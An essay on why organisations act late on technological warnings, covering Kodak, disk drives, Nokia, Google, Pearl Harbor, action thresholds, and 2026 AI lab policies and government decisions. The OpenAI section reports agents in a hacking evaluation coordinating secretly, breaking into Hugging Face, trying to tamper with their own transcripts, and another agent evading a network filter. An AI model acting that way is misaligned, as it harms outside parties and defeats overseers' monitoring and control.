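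Carie Mullins and colleagues scored hundreds of forecasts from many sources for the US Defense Department. In a 2013 paper based on this work, Mullins, Shannon Fye and two co-authors tested nine features of a forecast and found that only two clearly affected accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods such as extending a trend were more accurate than qualitative ones such as expert opinion. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the researchers could not explain why from their data.

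Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar pattern in 2018, when they scored forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, but those about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new weapons.

These scores depend on judgement, because many old forecasts are vague. A panel that knows what happened can generously count "two-way pocket phones" as a description of the modern mobile phone, although Kahn and Wiener gave no price or number of users. AT&T's forecast looks much worse mainly because it contained a number. Predicting that something will exist is also easier than forecasting its market, since one working example may be enough to make the prediction come true.

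The 2013 study also found that forecasters predicted events too late as often as too early. Solar power and mobile phones, which nearly everyone underestimated, are therefore a poor basis for assuming that the next technology will also arrive faster than experts say.

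## Companies that saw a new technology coming and still lost

Kodak, which dominated film photography, saw digital cameras coming but still went bankrupt in 2012. One of its engineers built the first portable digital camera in 1975, and in 1978 the company correctly forecast that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s. AT&T's forecasters did not expect mobile phones to become popular, and people often wrongly tell a similar story about Kodak. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) traces the company's decisions through its documents and interviews with 23 former executives and technologists.

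### What Kodak knew and did

Kodak engineer Steve Sasson wrote in his 1976 report that a future camera might store colour pictures on a removable, reusable memory and send them over ordinary communication lines. His prototype recorded only 10,000 pixels. Kodak patented it but didn't sell it, because managers thought the pictures were too coarse, the camera would cost too much, and customers didn't want to look at photos on a screen. These objections were reasonable at the time. The head of the division let the work continue, but told Sasson's manager that he hoped it would fail.

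In 1981 Sony presented an electronic still camera, and one of the largest retailers that developed Kodak's film asked whether it should worry. Vince Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, studied the technology and how quickly people were likely to adopt it. He concluded that digital photography could replace film but that Kodak had roughly ten years to prepare, according to *How Kodak Failed* (2018).

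In the 1990s, Kodak expected digital photography to catch on sooner than it did. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, told Vinokurova and Kapoor that Kodak had thought digital "would come fast" and needed an interim strategy when it didn't. Worldwide sales of digital cameras didn't reach a million a year until 1999, and Kodak's digital division lost a lot of money on products that few people wanted yet.

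Kodak also looked for other businesses. In 1988 it paid $5.1 billion for the drug company Sterling, hoping to find medicines among the 500,000 chemicals it had registered during its work on film. Other drug companies then merged into much larger rivals, and Kodak, in debt from the purchase, couldn't afford enough research to compete. It gave up Sterling in 1994. Fisher later held merger talks with companies including Xerox, Intel and Hewlett-Packard, but none of them bought Kodak.

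By 2004 Kodak was selling more digital cameras in the United States than anyone else, but it struggled to make money on them. From 2005 a new chief executive tried inkjet printers, which Kodak sold for about $50 more than its rivals, with ink at half the usual price. The company ran short of cash while paying to close film factories, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

### Why film profits and skills did not carry over

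Kodak had always made most of its money after it sold the camera. In 1900 its Brownie camera cost $1, a roll of film cost 15 cents, and developing and printing it cost 40 cents. The founder, George Eastman, believed every camera would use at least 20 rolls, which meant $11 of film and processing for each $1 camera. At its height, Kodak had almost 70% of the US film market and a gross margin of nearly 70%, according to the University of Cambridge's *The rise and fall of Kodak's moment*.

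Digital cameras need no film, and consumer electronics have much lower margins than film. At a 20% gross margin, for example, Kodak would have to sell $35 worth of digital cameras to replace the $7 gross profit from $10 of film.

Kodak's skills in manufacturing film didn't transfer to digital cameras. Shih (2016) describes in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* how workers coated a plastic base with up to 24 layers of chemicals while it moved at 300 feet a minute, then cut and packed the film, all in the dark. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could do this well enough, and at a large enough scale, to challenge Kodak. But a good engineer could build a digital camera from parts that suppliers sold to anyone. Kodak invented important parts of the image sensor, but it had little hope of competing with chip makers that also served much larger markets.

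Film factories were also hard to shrink. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $100 million a year and spends $1 on materials for each roll. At 100 million rolls a year, a roll costs $2 to make, and at 25 million it costs $5. If the company raises its price to cover this, more customers switch to digital. Shih remembers one type of film that sold less than a single production batch in a year. Kodak couldn't make a batch and store it for years, because film expires.

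Shih concedes that Kodak's managers didn't fully recognise how badly digital photography would hurt printing. This was a serious mistake, because paper and ink were the obvious replacement for film profits. Polaroid's chief executive was also counting on people to keep printing pictures. He said in 1997 that without printed pictures, Polaroid, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard would all be in trouble.

Shih is not a neutral witness, because he ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003. Vinokurova and Kapoor also interviewed him, so the two accounts are not fully independent. In a comment on Shih's article, Stephen Waybright, who worked on digital imaging at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, pointed to the years before Shih arrived. *Festschrift*, a historical study of research at Kodak, blames a conservative management culture that was slow to take up new opportunities.

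The dates of Kodak's forecasts and products are hard to reconcile with the story that nobody there was watching digital photography. Incentives probably did more damage than poor observation, since every successful digital product threatened a film business with a 70% margin. But incentives don't explain why the separate digital division, which had no film business to protect, couldn't turn its large market share into lasting profits before smartphones replaced most cameras. If documents from the 1980s showed that senior managers never saw or never believed Barabba's study, internal reporting would deserve more of the blame. Evidence in those documents that managers had rejected digital products that could have stayed profitable would greatly strengthen the case that incentives were to blame.

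### How Fujifilm survived

Fujifilm faced the same technology with similar skills, and it is still a large company. King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, call it a myth that digital cameras saved the company. In their account, Fujifilm used its knowledge of chemicals and information technology to build businesses in coatings, cosmetics and document processing, while its cameras barely covered their costs.

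Kodak had tried something similar with Sterling. Kodak also owned Eastman Chemical, which it spun off in 1994 and which became a major maker of industrial chemicals. In hindsight, Shih suggests, Kodak might have done better by keeping it, but in 1994 film was still very profitable and Kodak wanted to concentrate on imaging.

Fujifilm didn't need to win in digital cameras to survive, because it found other uses for what it could already do. The comparison makes it less likely that better forecasts of digital photography would have saved Kodak. But one survivor can't prove that diversification was the right strategy, especially since Kodak also tried it and failed.

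### Disk drives and Christensen's theory

Kodak had set up its separate digital division on the advice of management experts. Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor, is the best-known advocate of such divisions and worked with Kodak himself, according to *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*. His 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma* tries to explain how well-managed companies can lose to a product worse than their own.

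Christensen based the theory on the hard disk industry of the 1970s and 1980s. Every few years someone introduced a smaller drive that held less data. The leading companies asked their best customers about it, and those customers wanted more storage instead. So the companies put their money into the larger drives, which also earned more. New companies sold the small drives to buyers who cared more about size, such as makers of portable computers. The small drives then improved until they held enough for the original customers too, and by then the new companies had years of experience making them.

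Suppose desktop computers need 40 megabytes of storage and a new small drive holds 20. The need grows by 20% a year, and the drive's capacity grows by 50%. After three years the drive holds 67 megabytes and desktops need 69, and a few weeks later the drive holds enough. If a company asks its desktop customers about the drive at any point in those three years, they will say they don't want it.

Seagate is the standard example. It led the market for the 5.25-inch drives used in desktop computers and had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive in the mid-1980s. Its main customers weren't interested, so Seagate put the project aside. Conner Peripherals, a new company, sold 3.5-inch drives to computer makers that wanted smaller machines, and Seagate had to catch up.

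Everyone in this account acted sensibly. Customers truthfully said what they wanted, and managers believed them. Seagate knew about the technology because it had built the drive itself. But it forecast demand by asking its existing customers, who were the wrong people to ask, and it had little incentive to look for others because these customers paid well.

### What happened when critics checked the cases

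The historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's theory in The New Yorker in 2014. In a passage quoted by the blog e-Literate, she objected that his book consisted of "handpicked case studies", which can't show how many companies listened to their customers and did well. She also pointed out that Seagate was still one of the largest drive makers decades later, and that Christensen had predicted in 2007 that the iPhone would not succeed.

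Christensen had argued that statistical tests were too blunt and that careful study of individual cases supported the theory. King and Baatartogtokh therefore took 77 cases from two of his books and asked experts whether each one had the four features that the theory describes:

| Feature | Cases that had it, out of 77 |
| --- | --- |
| Established companies were steadily improving their products | 53 |
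| The products were exceeding what customers needed | 17 |
| Established companies could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| They floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

The second row accounts for most of the poor result, because it meant that no more than 17 cases could have all four features, however well they fitted the rest of the theory. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), which gives the counts for the separate features, calls this a very literal test and interprets the result more cautiously. The study had only 79 experts for 77 cases, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, so most cases depend on one person's opinion. King had already criticized the theory and published two articles testing it, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory*.

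But these were Christensen's own examples, so they should have fitted the theory unusually well. The third row is the most useful for judging what better monitoring could achieve, because it shows that in 30 of the 77 cases the experts doubted that the established companies could have responded. A post office that correctly forecast the rise of email still wouldn't have had the skills of an internet company, and a sawmill had no particular advantage in making plastics.

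The theory has also led to wrong predictions. In the 1990s Christensen and a colleague warned that disk drive companies were ignoring 1.8-inch drives as they had ignored earlier small formats. A marketing executive at Conner disagreed publicly. They replied that he was making the mistake they had described, but he turned out to be right. The 1.8-inch drive sold well for some years in Apple's iPod, but larger formats continued to dominate and nobody makes it any more. A start-up with a very thin camera hoped that large companies would ignore the product because it was "disruptive". One of them noticed it and brought out a better camera, and the start-up had to leave the market.

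Incentives are still a good explanation for Seagate's delay. An expert who had researched the industry told King and Baatartogtokh that the 3.5-inch case fit the theory, but that Seagate and its rivals usually responded effectively to new formats. They had similar customers then, so listening to customers can't be enough to make a company fail. Incentives wouldn't explain even Seagate's delay if its records showed that engineers had stopped the project over technical faults or production costs.

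### What Nokia's managers told their bosses

At the end of 2007, about half of the world's smartphones were Nokias. The company had learned about Apple's iPhone roughly a year before its launch and had a fairly good description of it. When a market review warned that Nokia had no touch-screen phones, the chief executive forwarded it to his staff with the instruction "Please take action on this." He kept raising the subject in executive meetings. Nokia didn't launch a high-end, touch-only phone to match the iPhone until October 2010.

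Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, tried to find out what had gone wrong in between. They conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. They also give the companies' shares of the smartphone market:

| Company | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nokia | 49% | 41% | 39% | 34% |
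| BlackBerry's maker | 10% | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Apple | 3% | 7% | 14% | 16% |

Top managers were afraid of competitors and of investors who expected good results every quarter. They pressed middle managers hard to deliver new phones quickly. Middle managers worried much more about their own bosses than about Apple. Interviewees described a chairman who shouted at people in front of their colleagues and an executive who hit a table so hard that fruit flew off it. People who said a deadline was impossible risked losing responsibilities to someone who promised to meet it.

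Middle managers promised too much and hid delays. One recalled a supervisor telling him to move the data points on a chart before it went to higher executives. In another unit, people who expected to be late said nothing because they hoped a different unit would have to admit a delay first.

The false reports also led to bad decisions that looked reasonable at the time. A top manager said phones came out one or two years late, but people always described them as a month or two from completion. Suppose a phone's software needs a six-month repair. If managers believe the phone is two months from launch, the repair looks like a long, unnecessary delay. If they get the same two-month estimate every month and the phone launches 18 months later, the company has skipped a repair it had time to make.

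Nokia's main operating system, Symbian, badly needed that kind of work. Its design was old, and programmers kept adding patches for individual phones while the company ran 40 to 50 phone projects a year. Nokia's first touch-screen phone came out about a year and a half late. In 2009 the N97, which was supposed to beat the iPhone, surprised top managers by working so poorly that one of them called it a "total fiasco".

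Information also failed to travel downwards. One top manager knew that Symbian had to be replaced but feared that admitting it would hurt sales and morale. Many middle managers therefore had no reason to doubt that Nokia was ahead. They compared its future phones with Apple's existing ones, and some dismissed the iPhone because it lacked 3G. Old-style smartphones were also selling so well that some staff asked why Nokia needed touch screens.

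### How strong the case against fear is

The interviews took place after Nokia had lost, and people who worked on a failure have good reason to blame frightening bosses. Vuori and Huy tried to correct for this by asking people at different levels about the same events and by checking their accounts against internal documents, such as a 2007 consultant's report that had already identified a lack of courage as a problem. They also sent a summary of their findings to 331 former managers and asked especially for disagreement. Only 37 replied, and all but three confirmed the main findings.

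Fear alone doesn't explain Nokia's failure. Vuori and Huy note that Steve Jobs also frightened people at Apple, but he understood the technology well and spent part of every day for six months working on the iPhone's display, so staff would have found it hard to mislead him about its progress. Nokia's top managers admitted that they had no real expertise in software. A leader who can't judge a prototype needs either honest reports or someone outside the project to test it.

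The evidence still suggests that internal reporting was the main failure. Nokia had recognized the threat, and its leaders wanted to respond. Even accurate reports might not have been enough, since replacing an operating system takes years. Samsung did well by adopting Google's Android, but Nokia's leaders dreaded becoming only a hardware maker. One admitted they had believed the optimistic reports partly because the alternative was "horrible".

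Minutes or schedules from 2007 to 2009 could overturn this explanation by showing that top managers had received realistic dates and ignored them. Some evidence already points that way. One top manager recalled that software staff had tried to say things weren't going well and that others had ignored their concerns.

Nokia gave up its own smartphone software in 2011, agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft in 2013, and survived by concentrating on network equipment. Vuori and Huy (2022) studied that change in *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making*. According to *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018), which summarises their research, the board set new rules for how it and top managers talked to each other. It also asked for many options instead of one plan and encouraged managers to look at data that contradicted their instincts. This seems sensible, but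 the study covers only one company, so it can't separate the effect of the new rules from that of already having a network business.

### Google and ChatGPT

Google had even less reason than Nokia to be surprised. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models and the "T" in ChatGPT. The company announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 and a stronger one, LaMDA, in 2021. Two of Meena's main developers left that year after Google declined to release their work to the public. By August 2022 Google was letting small groups try LaMDA in a restricted app, but it had no public chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

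Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, told staff at a meeting in December that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation far more than a start-up's, so the company had to move more cautiously. Chatbots did invent facts, and people relied on Google for correct ones. The month ChatGPT came out, Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days of criticism over its false answers.

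Unlike OpenAI, Google also had a search business to protect. In 2022 search advertising brought in $162 billion, or 57% of its parent company's revenue. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives users fewer reasons to click on an advertisement. Chatbots also cost more to run. The chairman of Google's parent company estimated in early 2023 that a chatbot exchange probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

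Within weeks, Google's managers declared a "code red" and moved teams to AI products. In February 2023 the company announced a chatbot called Bard. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, and in December it introduced the first Gemini models. In 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back the two developers who had left, along with some of their staff.

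By the start of 2026 Google had largely recovered. Its Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users, although ChatGPT had more than that every week. Google's search advertising revenue had grown to about $225 billion in 2025, despite some people's fears that chatbots would destroy it. OpenAI had declared a "code red" of its own in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3. But Google was not clearly ahead in September 2026, when the three highest-scoring models on Epoch's capabilities index came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

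Google could recover from a late start because most of its assets were still useful, whereas Kodak's coating machines could not be used to make digital cameras. Google's researchers, data centres and AI chips were as useful for chatbots as for its earlier products, and it could offer Gemini to billions of people who already used its search engine and phones.

Incentives seem to have held Google back, since it had the technology and its leaders knew about it. But forecasting failed too, as hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to become so popular, including OpenAI, which released it as a research preview. If internal forecasts from 2021 or 2022 showed that Google's leaders expected little demand for a chatbot, the incentive explanation would be much weaker, because a company doesn't need to protect its advertising from a product it thinks few people will use. Test results showing that LaMDA was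 too unreliable to release would also weaken the incentive explanation, because they would suggest that Google delayed out of ordinary caution.

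## When a warning leads to action

Nokia and Google saw a new technology coming and still responded late, and Eisenhower had an accurate warning about Sputnik but chose not to race. People who receive a correct warning often can't tell it from the wrong ones that arrive with it. If they can, they still have to decide whether acting is worthwhile, usually before the evidence is clear.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

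Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic study of an unheeded warning. In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. On 24 September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. Officials in Washington could read a translation by 9 October, two months before Japan attacked the harbour and killed about 2,400 Americans.

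The message looks unmistakable now, but at the time Japanese consulates were also reporting on ships in Manila, Panama and other ports, and some officers thought Tokyo was just being thorough. Wohlstetter uses "signal" for evidence that points to the coming event and "noise" for evidence that is irrelevant or misleading. She argues that Washington had plenty of signals but far more noise, and that the two are easy to tell apart only afterwards.

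Suppose an official reads 1,000 alarming messages a year, five of which concern a real attack, and she judges 90% of the messages correctly. She will flag about 104 as serious, but only four or five of those will be real. A minister who acted on every flag would be wrong 96% of the time and would soon stop acting on them.

Officers' expectations made the warnings before Pearl Harbor harder to interpret. On 27 November 1941, the Navy sent its Pacific commander what it called a "war warning", but the likely targets it listed were in Southeast Asia. The Army's commander in Hawaii, who got a similar message, prepared for sabotage and had his planes parked close together, which made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, radar operators saw a large formation of planes about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell. The officer on duty was expecting American bombers from California and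 told the operators not to worry.

### Can better organisation prevent such failures?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that some warning failures are inevitable. He wrote that the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who receive intelligence, not from the people who collect it, and that every organisational remedy has drawbacks. If analysts always report the worst case, leaders spend too much on threats that never come and then stop listening. If an agency appoints someone to argue against the majority view, colleagues get used to the objections and ignore them. If several agencies report separately, leaders can pick the report they like.

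Israel's experience in 1973 fits this argument. In the spring Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, and Israel took expensive precautions, although its military intelligence chief thought an attack unlikely. No attack came. When Egypt massed troops again in the autumn, he still thought war unlikely, and he was easier to believe because he had been right in the spring. Israel ordered full mobilisation only on 6 October, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

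Betts thought warning had some use, but in later work he also advised governments to plan defences that could withstand a surprise. A hospital, for example, could keep backup records offline, which helps in a cyberattack whether or not anyone foresees it.

Other scholars are more hopeful. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued in 1991 that no intercepted message had mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. In his view, the United States lacked good signals rather than overlooking them among irrelevant information. The Battle of Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor, supports his view. Navy codebreakers could by then read parts of Japan's main naval code and suspected that "AF", the target of a coming attack, was Midway Island. Analysts in Washington were unsure, so the codebreakers arranged for the base at Midway to radio in plain English that it was short of fresh water. They soon intercepted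 a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. The American commander sent three aircraft carriers to wait near Midway, and their planes sank four Japanese carriers.

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compared failures like Pearl Harbor with successes like Midway. He found that leaders rarely acted on general warnings, however many they received, but did act on precise warnings about a particular attack if they were willing to listen. In *Spying Blind* (2007), Amy Zegart blames the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 largely on organisational weaknesses that earlier reviews had identified.

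Many failures look more preventable than Betts suggests, though he is surely right that no system will catch everything. The Midway codebreakers used a simple test to confirm a suspicion so that a commander could act on it. Before asking a minister for money, an AI testing team could similarly have a model attack a copy of a real hospital network.

### How sure to be before acting

A decision-maker can work out how likely a threat has to be before acting makes sense. Let C be the cost of a protective measure, L the loss it would prevent if the threat is real, and p the probability that the threat is real. Acting costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, or p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than C, which means:

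p > C / L

Suppose new hospital software costs $30 million. A successful attack would cost $300 million, and the software would prevent 80% of that, so the loss avoided, L, is $240 million. The ministry should act if the probability of an attack is above 30/240, or 12.5%. When the probability is just above that, about seven in eight warnings will be false alarms, but acting on them is still sensible.

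Now suppose the ministry gets 100 such warnings over the years. Forty of them each have a 5% chance of being right, 40 have a 25% chance and 20 have a 60% chance, so on average 24 are right. The ministry's total costs depend on when it acts:

| When the ministry acts | Unnecessary measures | Misses | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | 24 | $5.76 billion |
| At 60% | 8 | 12 | $3.48 billion |
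| At 25% or more | 38 | 2 | $2.28 billion |
| Always | 76 | 0 | $3.00 billion |

Acting whenever the probability is 25% or higher costs the least, even though 38 of the 60 measures turn out to be unnecessary. A newspaper that counted only false alarms would judge this policy far worse than acting at 60%.

The figures in the table hold only if hospitals obey every order. Betts warned that a more sensitive warning system produces more false alarms, which make people less responsive. If acting at 25% made hospitals ignore more than about a third of the orders, the ministry would do better to act only at 60% and keep their full cooperation.

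Waiting for another measurement can also be worthwhile. Suppose that in six months the ministry would know whether the threat was real, but could then prevent only $120 million of the loss. If it waited, it would spend the $30 million only if the threat was real, for a net gain of $90 million. Acting immediately would be better only if the probability of a real threat were above 20%. If a six-month delay left no time to prevent any of the loss, the threshold would return to 12.5%.

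People usually disagree about the probability of harm (p) and its size (L), not about the arithmetic. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will set L so high that almost any probability justifies almost any measure, and they can't use the formula to settle an argument with someone who thinks that outcome is impossible.

### Lead time

A response takes time, and the technology keeps improving while officials work on it. Capability grows over that time by a factor of:

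2^(response time / doubling time)

If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months and a response takes a year, models will be able to do tasks eight times as long by the time the response is ready. A government that waited until models reached its 40-hour threshold would have its defences ready when models could do 320-hour tasks, or eight working weeks. To have its defences ready at the 40-hour threshold, it would need to start preparing when models could do five-hour tasks.

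| Response takes | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 8 times |

In the hacking example, the doubling time was three months, so a response that takes a year would have to start when models could do 2.5-hour tasks. They reached that point in August, five months before the January test. By then the team had tested only the two-hour model, so it had one measurement and no trend. To start in time, officials would have to act on weak evidence.

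The best way around this is to separate slow, cheap preparations from expensive ones. Because C is small for the cheap ones, a ministry can list its vulnerable systems, draft the order and agree on who will pay while the probability is still low. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend that governments take this approach to AI research automation, preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges.

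There is also reason to doubt that any doubling time will last. If AI fully automated AI research, and returns to research stayed at the levels estimated from past data, the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. The estimate assumes no other bottlenecks and relies on limited data, but even with a much smaller acceleration, a response that took a year would come too late.

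### RAND's triggers

Sarma and colleagues want planners to choose concrete triggers for reassessing their plans. They suggest reassessing when AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise any plan that assumes AGI is far away.

Both triggers need more detail to work. At Anthropic in August 2026, AI did at least large pieces of the work in more than 90% of research but led only 26% of it, so whether the research trigger had been reached depends on what "substantially automated" means. The software trigger doesn't specify a success rate, and a model might finish one such project in five long before anyone could rely on it.

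Sarma and colleagues also suggest that governments can adjust workforce policy in response to observed effects such as job losses. That avoids paying to retrain people for changes that never come. But job losses are among the last effects to appear in the data, so this approach suits only measures that a government can introduce quickly.

### OpenAI's "Critical" model

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. Under the 2025 version, a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI was then supposed to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

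On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it formally classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, about seven months after it first treated a model as High. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

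The threshold did lead to action, and OpenAI started before it was certain, as the formula recommends when the possible loss is large. But OpenAI itself decided whether Astra had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough, and it began releasing the model to customers within two days.

The threshold's effect is also hard to separate from that of an accident. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board. They broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts, as Chan, Winter and colleagues describe. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused more work after another agent got around a network filter.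 It then shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Reuters. Incidents and bad behaviour in tests seem to have prompted at least as much of OpenAI's caution as the capability threshold did.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's threshold for AI research automation is more precise. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model could meet it by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic can also meet it through "dramatic acceleration", which has these conditions:

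- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier pace. The comparison is both with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest it ever sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

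In Anthropic's example of what doubling means, compute grows threefold in a normal year and better methods make it three times as effective, for a total gain of nine times. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If compute still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which would normally take three years.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling researchers' speed does not double their discoveries, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. She estimates that AI must make researchers four to nine times as fast to double overall progress, and perhaps ten times as fast to sustain that doubling, because each new improvement is harder to find. She calls this very uncertain but notes that it is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff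 reported. Those polls are weak evidence, so the match adds little support. But if she is even roughly right, AI will have transformed a company's research well before the company's overall pace doubles.

Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. This was her own opinion, not METR's, and she had not seen the unredacted report. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration is close to two but too uncertain to settle the question. If Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch had been 20% faster than the period METR used, using that stretch as the baseline would lower the estimate to 1.6-fold.

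Anthropic's position changed within weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), an article that credits a bot as co-author, compares the documents Anthropic filed before its share sale. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and that in the past it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models.

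The two judgements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count progress it expects. This is sensible because a benchmark shows an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in Anthropic's private August report already implied a 1.97-times acceleration, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

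But outsiders cannot fully check the new judgement, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it had redacted its forecasts from METR's report. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so an official who followed those pages but not the share filings would have missed the news.

### What crossing the threshold required

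Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. At that level, it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that outsiders review. According to Anthropic (2026), the security projects had started by April, seven months before it met the threshold.

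Anthropic recommends stricter standards for the whole industry. Developers should be able to argue convincingly that even hackers backed by the most powerful states are unlikely to steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. They should be able to argue the same about their own insiders, including the chief executive. The company says it can't commit to meeting these standards unilaterally.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did, and to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It acknowledges that this had not happened yet.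 It has kept some commitments that apply when it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

The formula for acting early shows why a company might reason this way. Suppose a pause costs a company $2 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm, of which the company itself would bear $5 billion. Society should want the pause if the danger is more than 4% likely, but the company would save money only above 40%. If competitors carry on and the pause prevents only a fifth of the harm, society's threshold rises to 20%. The company would then spend $2 billion to avoid at most $1 billion of its own losses, so it would lose money by pausing even if the danger were certain.

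This is a good argument for rules that bind every company, but a weaker defence of dropping the pledge, because every developer can use the same argument and then nobody stops. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. So readers who had taken the pledge as binding were mistaken, but a threshold is much less useful for planning if the company can change the consequences before reaching it.

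At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. These details come from *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile Freedom Bunker article that quotes Amodei's essay.

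Anthropic must now wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished three models between July and October, an average gap of at most two months, so under a 90-day rule it would often finish a new model before the waiting period for the last one ended.

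Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If capability doubles every four months, competitors' models become about 27% more capable in six weeks. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected in the same article that Amodei's plan relies on trustworthy regulators and would let established companies write rules that keep others out.

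Other critics think Anthropic is doing too little. Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's safety standards are still inadequate and that by racing to build superintelligence it encourages others to race. After METR's report, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until security and alignment were much better, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Zvi warns against plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and also against plans that fail if nothing decisive happens that year.

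### The US decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The US government took much more forceful action in June 2026, without a published threshold. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic took them offline. The government later reopened access, and it also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

Transformer attributes the Mythos and Fable decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president. They included his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department formally made the decision, seems to have had less influence. Wiles and Bessent then pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

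CAISI was only marginally involved. Its head reportedly received a technical briefing, but the centre's own tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer's account relies partly on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting. Officials may have used classified evidence from elsewhere, so the account doesn't prove that they decided without technical information.

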